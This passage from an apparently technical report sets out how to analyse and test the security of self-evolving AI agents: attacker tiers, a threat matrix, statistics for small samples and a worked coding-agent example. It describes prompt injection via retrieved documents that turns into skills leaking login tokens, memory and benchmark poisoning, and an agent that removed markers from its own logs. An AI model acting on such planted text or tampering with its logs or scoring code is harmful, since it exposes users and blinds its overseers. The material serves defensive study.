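But while the centre was in the wrong place, the detector may have rejected legitimate readings and accepted other malicious ones. To correct these errors, the operator has to replay the whole stream from the point of the attack, which is possible only if someone stored the rejected readings.

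*Machine unlearning* refers to methods that aim to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The most dependable method is to restore a copy of the model saved before it saw the data, then retrain without that data. For a large model, this can take almost as much computation as the original training. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the finished model until tests no longer show the unwanted behaviour, but those tests can miss a backdoor if nobody knows its trigger. Both approaches also require the defender to know which data to remove.

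Selective repair is difficult even for text. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, scaffold and language model. Where poisoning had succeeded, repair removed the immediate threat in 86.3% of cases, but preserved the legitimate memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. Deletion can also leave remnants. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) suggests checking whether each retrieved record is still valid before the agent sees it. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that a system should check safety when it accepts a change and again whenever it reuses the changed state.

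Restoring a system to an earlier state does not undo the actions it has taken since. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that restores snapshots of an agent's whole memory but does not cover arbitrary effects outside it. If the agent has emailed a password to an attacker, the owner still has to change the password. The source of the poison may also remain, so an agent that rereads a poisoned email after a rollback can store the same false preference again. The survey also describes a method that traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and recomputes only those, but some faults still recurred.

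Little is known about how well these controls work in deployed systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, found no long-term study of one, and no research that set targets for recovery time or for how much recent work a recovery may lose. It also found that almost all work on consistent rollback covered single agents. An operator who needs to know how long a recovery would take therefore has to rehearse one by planting a harmless marker in a test copy of the system, letting the copy evolve, and then trying to remove every trace of the marker.

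## How to carry out a security analysis of a system that changes itself

A recovery rehearsal with a planted marker tests one fault, which the operator chose. A security analysis has to work out which faults outsiders could plant, how they would do it, and how much harm would follow before anyone noticed. For a system with an update loop, the analysis has six steps:

1. List everything in the system that can change.
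2. Trace every path by which outside input reaches those parts.
3. Identify the evaluator and everyone who can influence it.
4. Define the attackers by the access they have.
5. Test the system over many updates.
6. Decide which events will require a new analysis.

The order of the steps matters because an analyst who starts from a list of known attacks may test an agent's memory thoroughly but miss that the agent also writes its own scheduled jobs.

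### Changeable parts and the paths to them

An analyst can find out what a system changes by copying all its files before an update, comparing them afterwards, and repeating this for a few weeks. This is more reliable than reading the design documents, because an agent may create files that its designers did not foresee. For each item that changed, the analyst records what wrote it, what reads it next and how to restore it. The list should also cover scoring code, logs, alarm thresholds and permissions, because an analysis that listed only skills and memories would have missed the agent that removed the markers from its own logs. Some changes do not appear in the local files, such as when a supplier replaces the language model but keeps its name.

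The analyst then traces each item back to the outside inputs that can affect it. In one attack by Lin and colleagues, a retrieved document contained a hidden instruction. The agent read the document during a session, and a second process then wrote a skill based on its review of that session. The skill looked like a tool for checking login tokens, but it also sent each token to an outside address.

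Chen and colleagues examine each hop on such a path for a change in persistence, observability, authority, scope or reversibility. Here the text gained persistence when the review process saved it, and authority when it became code that the agent could run. Calling the whole incident "prompt injection" would hide the hop where a control could have stopped it, and could lead to the wrong repair. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a misaligned model. An operator who confused the two might retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place.

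A simple way to find paths is to put a different made-up product name into each source of input and search the system for those names after every update. This finds only literal copies. A model that summarises a session may drop the name but keep an instruction that appeared with it, so the analyst should also plant harmless preferences, such as an unusual date format, and check whether the system follows them in later work.

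In a group of agents, the analyst also has to record which component called which. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which web content misled the program coordinating several agents, and harmful code ran in 58% to 90% of attacks. This could happen even when the individual agents refused the harmful request, so an analyst who only searched for agents that had absorbed the malicious text could miss the cause.

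### The evaluator and the people around it

An evaluator consists of test tasks, scoring code, the records the code reads, and a rule that turns scores into a choice. An attacker who controls any one of these may be able to influence the choice. Someone who publishes a poisoned benchmark controls the tasks, a dishonest worker in a distributed run controls the reported numbers, and a customer controls a rating. For each part, the analyst lists who can write to it, including the system itself.

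A useful exercise is to take a version of the system that is known to be worse, such as one that skips a security check, and ask what would make the evaluator select it. If an outsider could cause this through permitted actions, the evaluator should be listed as an attack path. If the evaluator would select the worse version anyway, its score leaves out something that matters, and the system could adopt that version without an attacker.

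### Five kinds of access

Lin and colleagues sort attackers into five *access tiers* by the channel they control.

| Tier | What the attacker controls | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User interface | Ordinary requests | A user states a false company policy |
| 2. Outside data | Material that the agent retrieves | Someone hides an instruction in a bug report |
| 3. Evaluation signal | Scores, ratings or other feedback | Someone rates insecure code highly |
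| 4. Supply chain | Models, data or tools before deployment | Someone publishes a malicious tool package |
| 5. Peer agent | Another agent or its messages | A compromised agent shares a false memory |

One attacker can have several kinds of access. For example, an attacker who poisons a benchmark fits tiers 3 and 4, because the benchmark supplies the score and is also downloaded.

Persistence narrows the gap between these tiers, an effect Lin and colleagues call *tier compression*. If a single request from a tier 1 attacker survives selection, the attacker gets a lasting effect that would otherwise require tier 4.

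The tiers compress more in some systems than in others. Dash and colleagues measured success rates for false facts of 27% for Hermes and 0.5% for OpenClaw. At those rates, an attacker would need on average about four independent attempts against Hermes and 200 against OpenClaw. Sending 200 messages takes little effort, so a low success rate protects a system only if something also limits the number of attempts.

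Tier compression concerns how long an effect lasts, not how many people it reaches. A user who plants a false memory in a private account harms only that account, while a poisoned tool package can reach every customer. The user's change can spread comparably far only if accounts share memory, skills or weights. An analyst should therefore note how long each attacker's change could last and how many people it could reach.

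### The Module-Lifecycle Attack Surface matrix

Lin and colleagues published their Module-Lifecycle Attack Surface matrix in June 2026. Its columns are the five steps from Bootstrap to Serve, and its rows are five *modules*, or groups of changeable parts.

| Module | What it contains | Example of a threat, with its step |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Model weights | Corrupted training data (Propose) |
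| Cognitive Resource | Prompts, memory, stored examples | Manipulated ranking of search results (Evaluate) |
| Execution | Tools and skills | Tools with excessive permissions (Bootstrap) |
| Self-Design | Workflow, guardrails and rules for making changes | Rewritten guardrails (Propose) |
| Collective | Relations between agents | Unplanned collusion (Serve) |

The matrix works well as a checklist because analysts who use it must consider combinations that are easy to overlook, such as tools at the Evaluate step. An accompanying catalogue lists nearly 60 threats, 12 of which can occur without an attacker.

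The severity ratings are less useful. Lin and colleagues rate 17 of the 25 cells critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, seven high, meaning that current defences are insufficient, and only one as partially mitigated. They based the ratings on their judgement of the literature, not on measured attack rates. The paper's colour-coded chart also uses a different scale, with five levels and "catastrophic" at the top.

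Their own experiment casts doubt on the claim that critical cells have no effective defence. Its 40 attack scenarios cover 20 cells, at least 12 of which must be critical, because only eight cells in the whole matrix are not. OpenClaw's approval gate held back all 40 attacks, so these critical cells had some defence, even if a user would have approved some of the attacks.

The ratings also apply to self-evolving agents in general. If a particular agent cannot change its model's weights, several threats in the Brain row do not apply to it. An analyst can keep the cells that apply, cross out the rest, and replace the ratings with test results.

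### What persisted in Hermes

Lin and colleagues chose OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source personal assistants with similar functions, because they learn differently. In Hermes, a background process reviews the agent's experience every few turns and writes executable skills without asking. OpenClaw learns through an optional plug-in, stores what it learns as data, and requires approval for new capabilities.

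The researchers wrote ten scenarios each for integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, ran each three times, and used GPT-5 as the language model. In Hermes, they sent every attack through both the ordinary installation of a skill, which includes a security scan, and the background review.

All 40 attacks persisted through the background review in all three runs. The security scanner stopped none of them, because by default Hermes does not scan skills it writes itself. On the installation route, the scanner stopped one attack and flagged three others in only one of three runs. The paper's abstract attributes the single block to the self-evolution route, but the detailed results place it on the installation route.

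"Persisted" here means Hermes saved a skill file to disk. The researchers did not test whether the file survived later updates, and a saved file does not show that the agent later used the skill or that harm followed. In one scenario, a user asked for a skill that would rewrite all the other skills and save improved versions beside the originals. Hermes wrote it, which counted as a successful attack on availability because repeated rewriting could fill the disk. In another, a user mentioned stress and a therapist in confidence, and Hermes wrote a skill that looked for words about psychological state. The second case is a more convincing failure because saving the profile was itself the harm.

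Chen and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claimed effect. For a malicious skill, an analyst could record separately whether the agent saved it, retrieved it, ran it and caused an outside effect. The Hermes result of 40 out of 40 applies to saving the skill.

The comparison between the frameworks is also somewhat circular. Lin and colleagues define an "evolution-native" system partly as one that exempts its own products from security scanning. They classify Hermes as such a system, so their finding that its scanner misses its own products largely follows from the definition. Because the two frameworks also differ in how they store, clean and approve what they learn, the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. Running Hermes with the scan switched on for its own skills would isolate the effect of the exemption.

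Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. The number of additional matrix cells that Hermes exposes is four in one part and seven in another, and the conclusion reports that the scanner blocked five of eight attacks instead of one of 40. The experiment does show that Hermes could turn all of these inputs into stored skills without a scan. It doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because the researchers chose the scenarios and tested only two frameworks.

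### Tests that continue through updates

Full tests of a self-modifying system are expensive, so it makes sense to check each link in an attack separately first. Roesner and Kohno did this before running complete evolutions. They also checked for "headroom", meaning that the original agent fails some of the poisoned tasks. If it passes them all, no change can improve its score on them, so selection has no basis for favouring one. These checks help to choose which attacks to test in full, but a link that fails ten times in a row may still work on the eleventh attempt.

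A full test needs a clean control that receives the same number of updates. It also helps to separate harm that comes from stored state from harm that later updates add. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which measures how well agents perform over long series of tasks, uses three conditions for this purpose: *reset*, which clears the stored state, *frozen*, which keeps it without further updates, and *evolving*, which allows updates. If $H$ is the share of harmful outputs after an attack, an analyst can calculate

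$$\Delta_{\text{stored}} = H_{\text{frozen}} - H_{\text{reset}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{updates}} = H_{\text{evolving}} - H_{\text{frozen}}$$

Suppose the three rates are 2%, 14% and 23%. The stored state accounts for 12 percentage points and the later updates for another nine, so freezing the agent would stop the growth but leave most of the harm. If the contribution of the later updates were negative, they would be repairing the damage. *EvoLink-Bench* warns that the evolving condition permits updates but doesn't guarantee them, so the analyst has to check the logs to see whether any took place.

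An analyst can find out which part of the system carries the contamination by letting only one part persist from one task to the next. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests the skill library this way, resetting everything else between tasks. Its attacker writes nine malicious tasks in three groups, which alternate with groups of related harmless tasks. A new agent then starts with only the final library. The experimenters save the library, the skills retrieved and the changes at every step, so they can trace a harmful skill to the task that produced it. This method would miss an attack that needs both a false memory and a skill, so one test should let every part of the system persist.

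A net score can hide regressions. An agent that passes 90 of 100 security tests both before and after an update may now fail five tests it used to pass, offset by five it used to fail. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends counting gains and losses separately.

It also matters which version of the system the analyst tests. Roesner and Kohno tested the highest-scoring agent that still carried the planted tool or instruction, which was not always the latest one. That suits a study of whether an attack is possible, but operators who want to know what users would receive should test the version they would deploy.

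The length of a test limits what it can find. If a harmful change has a 1% chance of appearing at each update, the chance that it appears during a 30-update test is 26%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 updates. Ten parallel runs of 30 updates provide about the same number of updates, but they cannot reveal a fault that needs 100 updates to build up in a single lineage. An analyst with a fixed budget therefore needs a few long runs as well as many short ones.

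### Measures

Researchers have measured these attacks in ways that are hard to compare. An analyst can make results more comparable by reporting five quantities, along with the details that affect them.

| Measure | Calculation | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| Poison per unit of changed behaviour | Poisoned inputs divided by the rise in harmful outputs over the clean control | Length of the inputs; total amount of data |
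| Persistence | Share of successful attacks that still cause harm after removal of the poisoned input | Number of further updates |
| Updates until contamination | Updates from the first poisoned input to the first harmful output on a held-out task | Runs that stayed clean |
| Time to detection | Time from the first harmful version to the alarm | Tasks served in that time |
| Time to recovery | Time from the alarm to a repaired system that stays clean | Updates observed after the repair |

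Suppose 40 poisoned bug reports raise the share of insecure programs from 2% to 12%. That averages four reports per percentage point, but four reports alone might have no effect. Some attacks work only above a threshold. In the fine-tuning study, for example, no trial with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. The analyst should therefore test several amounts of poisoned data and report the smallest one that causes an unacceptable change.

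Persistence depends on how quickly the system replaces its stored state. Wu and colleagues replaced half of the skill library each round, so their results do not directly predict what would happen in a library that keeps everything.

If an analysis counts the updates before contamination but leaves out the runs that stayed clean, an attack will look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose three runs become contaminated after two, three and four updates, and two are still clean after 20. The contaminated runs average three updates, but the median of all five runs is four, and 40% of the runs stayed clean for all 20 updates. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the insecure instruction appeared by generations one and two in SICA with Qwen3.5-397B, and by generations three and two in Hyperagents.

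Slower detection and recovery cause more harm. An agent that does 200 tasks a day will handle 1,000 while contaminated if detection takes four days and recovery takes one more, or 800 if the operator takes it out of service as soon as the contamination is detected. Recovery should count as complete only after updates have resumed. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs extend to items derived from a contaminated one, or whether they last once the system starts adapting again.

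### What small samples can show

Suppose a tester runs 30 independent trials and sees no harmful output. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

The system could therefore still produce a harmful output in nearly one of ten tasks. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on this rate.

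| Independent trials without a harmful output | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The usual error bar, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is misleading when the observed rate $\hat p$ is zero, because it is then zero too. This wrongly implies that 30 trials can prove the system safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

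Repeated runs of the same task make the problem worse. If an agent does ten tasks three times each and always treats a given task the same way, the 30 results contain only ten independent observations, and the limit rises from 9.5% to 26%. For $m$ runs of each task and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the effective number of trials is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

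With $\rho = 0.5$, 30 runs count as 15 independent runs, and the limit is 18%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which adjust for this kind of grouping and treat perfectly correlated results as one observation. They cannot help when every result is the same, because the correlation cannot be estimated from data without variation.

For a self-modifying system, each evolution run is a larger statistical cluster than a task, so thirty secure solutions from one evolved agent count as a single observation of whether the update process produces safe agents. Two clean runs would be compatible with a contamination rate as high as 78%, and two contaminated runs with a rate as low as 22%.

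Statistical corrections do not make up for having too few evolutions, so the tester needs to run more. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that improved versions still depend on the clusters in the sample. To support a claim that fewer than 10% of evolutions become contaminated, a tester needs 29 independent evolutions with no contamination in any of them. To support a claim of less than 1%, the tester needs 299.

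### When to repeat the analysis

Nobody can repeat the whole analysis after every update. Routine tests can cover ordinary updates, while a new analysis is necessary when an update creates a path, an attacker or an effect that the old one did not consider. The five properties that Chen and colleagues check at each hop also work as triggers:

- Persistence: notes that used to last for one session become permanent.
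- Observability: the system stops recording which memories it used.
- Authority: a stored suggestion becomes a standing instruction, or a skill gets permission to send email.
- Scope: one user's skill library becomes available to everyone.
- Reversibility: the operator trains the model on its stored memories, so that deleting a memory no longer removes its effect.

The operator should also repeat the analysis when the system gets a new source of input, its evaluator changes or its language model is replaced, and after any incident that the current analysis did not predict. To catch gradual change, the operator can compare each version with the one examined in the last full analysis, and repeat the analysis when their behaviour differs by more than a fixed limit. Comparing only consecutive versions would miss a large change made in many small steps.

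A program can check most of these triggers from a list of files, permissions and data sources. Like the evaluator, it should run outside the system's reach.

### A worked analysis of a coding agent

As an example, a company might run a coding agent that improves its own scaffold every night. The agent downloads the current version of a public benchmark, proposes changes to the scaffold, and puts the highest-scoring version into service the next morning. It can read bug reports and web pages, and it stores skills in a library that 40 developers share. Its language model is fixed. This design is close to existing research systems, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several agents that tune themselves on parts of SWE-bench.

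The system can change its scaffold, its skills and, unless file permissions prevent it, the scoring code and logs. Tracing the inputs gives five paths.

| Path | Attacker | Test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark task to log to scaffold | Benchmark publisher, or someone who alters a copy (tiers 3 and 4) | Evolve agents on poisoned and clean copies; scan their code on held-out tasks | Hold the new version if its code drops a security check that the original agent kept |
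| Bug report or web page to session record to skill | Anyone who can post (tier 2) | Plant a harmless instruction in one session, remove it and continue for 30 nights | Stop saving skills if the instruction affects a later session |
| Downloaded skill to copied code to new skill | Skill publisher (tier 4) | Plant a skill that contacts a test server; delete it and continue | Block agent-written skills if a copy contacts the server |
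| Developer's request to shared skill to another developer's work | Ordinary user (tier 1) | Plant a preference from one account and look for it from another | Separate the libraries if the preference crosses over |
| Agent to scoring code or logs | None needed | Try to edit both from the agent's account; score each winner again on another machine | Stop the nightly loop if an edit succeeds or the scores clearly disagree |

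The third path differs from the second in both the attacker and the test. A skill publisher supplies code that the agent can copy directly, whereas someone who posts a bug report relies on the agent to turn the text into a skill. Ying and colleagues studied the same kind of step with poisoned task records.

The benchmark path should come first, because it can affect all 40 developers and the evidence for it is strong. In SICA and Hyperagents, the insecure instruction appeared within one to three generations. At one update a night, a weekly review could come several days after the agent started writing insecure code. The company therefore needs an automatic check before each morning's release. It should also keep some test tasks private. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

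The morning check must not stop the agent for every chance fault. Suppose 1% of the original agent's programs contain a security fault. If the check uses 30 independent tasks and blocks any version that produces a fault, it will block about 26% of versions that are as safe as the original. A second stage reduces these false alarms. If the first stage finds a fault, the company keeps yesterday's version in service, runs the new one on 100 more tasks, and rejects it if at least five of the resulting programs are faulty. A version as safe as the original would fail this second stage about 0.3% of the time. A version that writes faulty code in 10% of tasks has a 96% chance of reaching the second stage and, if it does, a 98% chance of failing it.

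That catches about 94% of such versions on the first morning. It would not catch a backdoor that appears only with a rare trigger, or a type of fault the scanner does not recognise. The company should state both limits in the analysis, because the 94% figure applies only to visible faults on tasks similar to the test tasks.

To estimate how often a poisoned benchmark would succeed, the company could run 29 evolutions of 14 nights each, or 406 nightly updates. If none became contaminated, it could claim a rate below 10% for that poison, that language model and that period. If one of the first few did, it could stop testing and change the design, since a single success shows that the attack can work.

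### What changes for a retrained detector

A detector that an operator retrains every week has a shorter list of changeable parts, usually the fitted model, the alarm threshold and the stored data. It writes no skills and cannot edit the retraining program, so most of the matrix is empty. The main attackers are people who can send data for the detector to learn from. They may also be able to influence the evaluator if the operator takes test recordings from live traffic. A week of poisoned traffic would then contaminate the training data and the test in the same way, so the test also needs trusted recordings from another source.

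For a simple detector, the analyst can calculate part of the result before testing. Suppose each retraining sets the centre to the average of last week's accepted readings. An attacker supplies a share $v$ of them, all at the edge of the accepted region, while the honest readings stay in place and within range. If $c_t$ is the distance that the centre has moved after $t$ retrainings, then

$$c_{t+1} = v\,(c_t + r)$$

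With $v = 10\%$, the centre moves $0.100r$ in the first week and reaches $0.110r$ in the second. The limit is $0.111r$, the same as for a detector that learns from every reading. Almost all of this movement happens at the first retraining, so a longer test would add little here. A 10% share would let through some of the web attacks that Kloft and Laskov measured, since the nearest typical ones lay $0.06r$ beyond the edge. A 5% share would move the centre by at most $0.053r$, slightly too little to let those attacks through.

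A suitable stopping rule for this detector is to withhold the new model if its centre lies more than $0.05r$ from the centre of the trusted recordings, until someone finds an ordinary cause such as a replaced sensor. There is time to look for one because the detector retrains weekly rather than after every reading. More complex detectors need longer tests, since Rubinstein and colleagues' gradual attack took three weeks.

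Simulation also takes much less computation than it does for an agent. An analyst can replay recorded traffic thousands of times with different attacks, but if all the recordings come from one week at one site, those runs still amount to a single sample of normal traffic. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* makes the same point about benchmarks, where no method can estimate the variation between sources from a single source. The operator would learn more about false alarms from recordings of ten different weeks than from another 10,000 replays of the same week.
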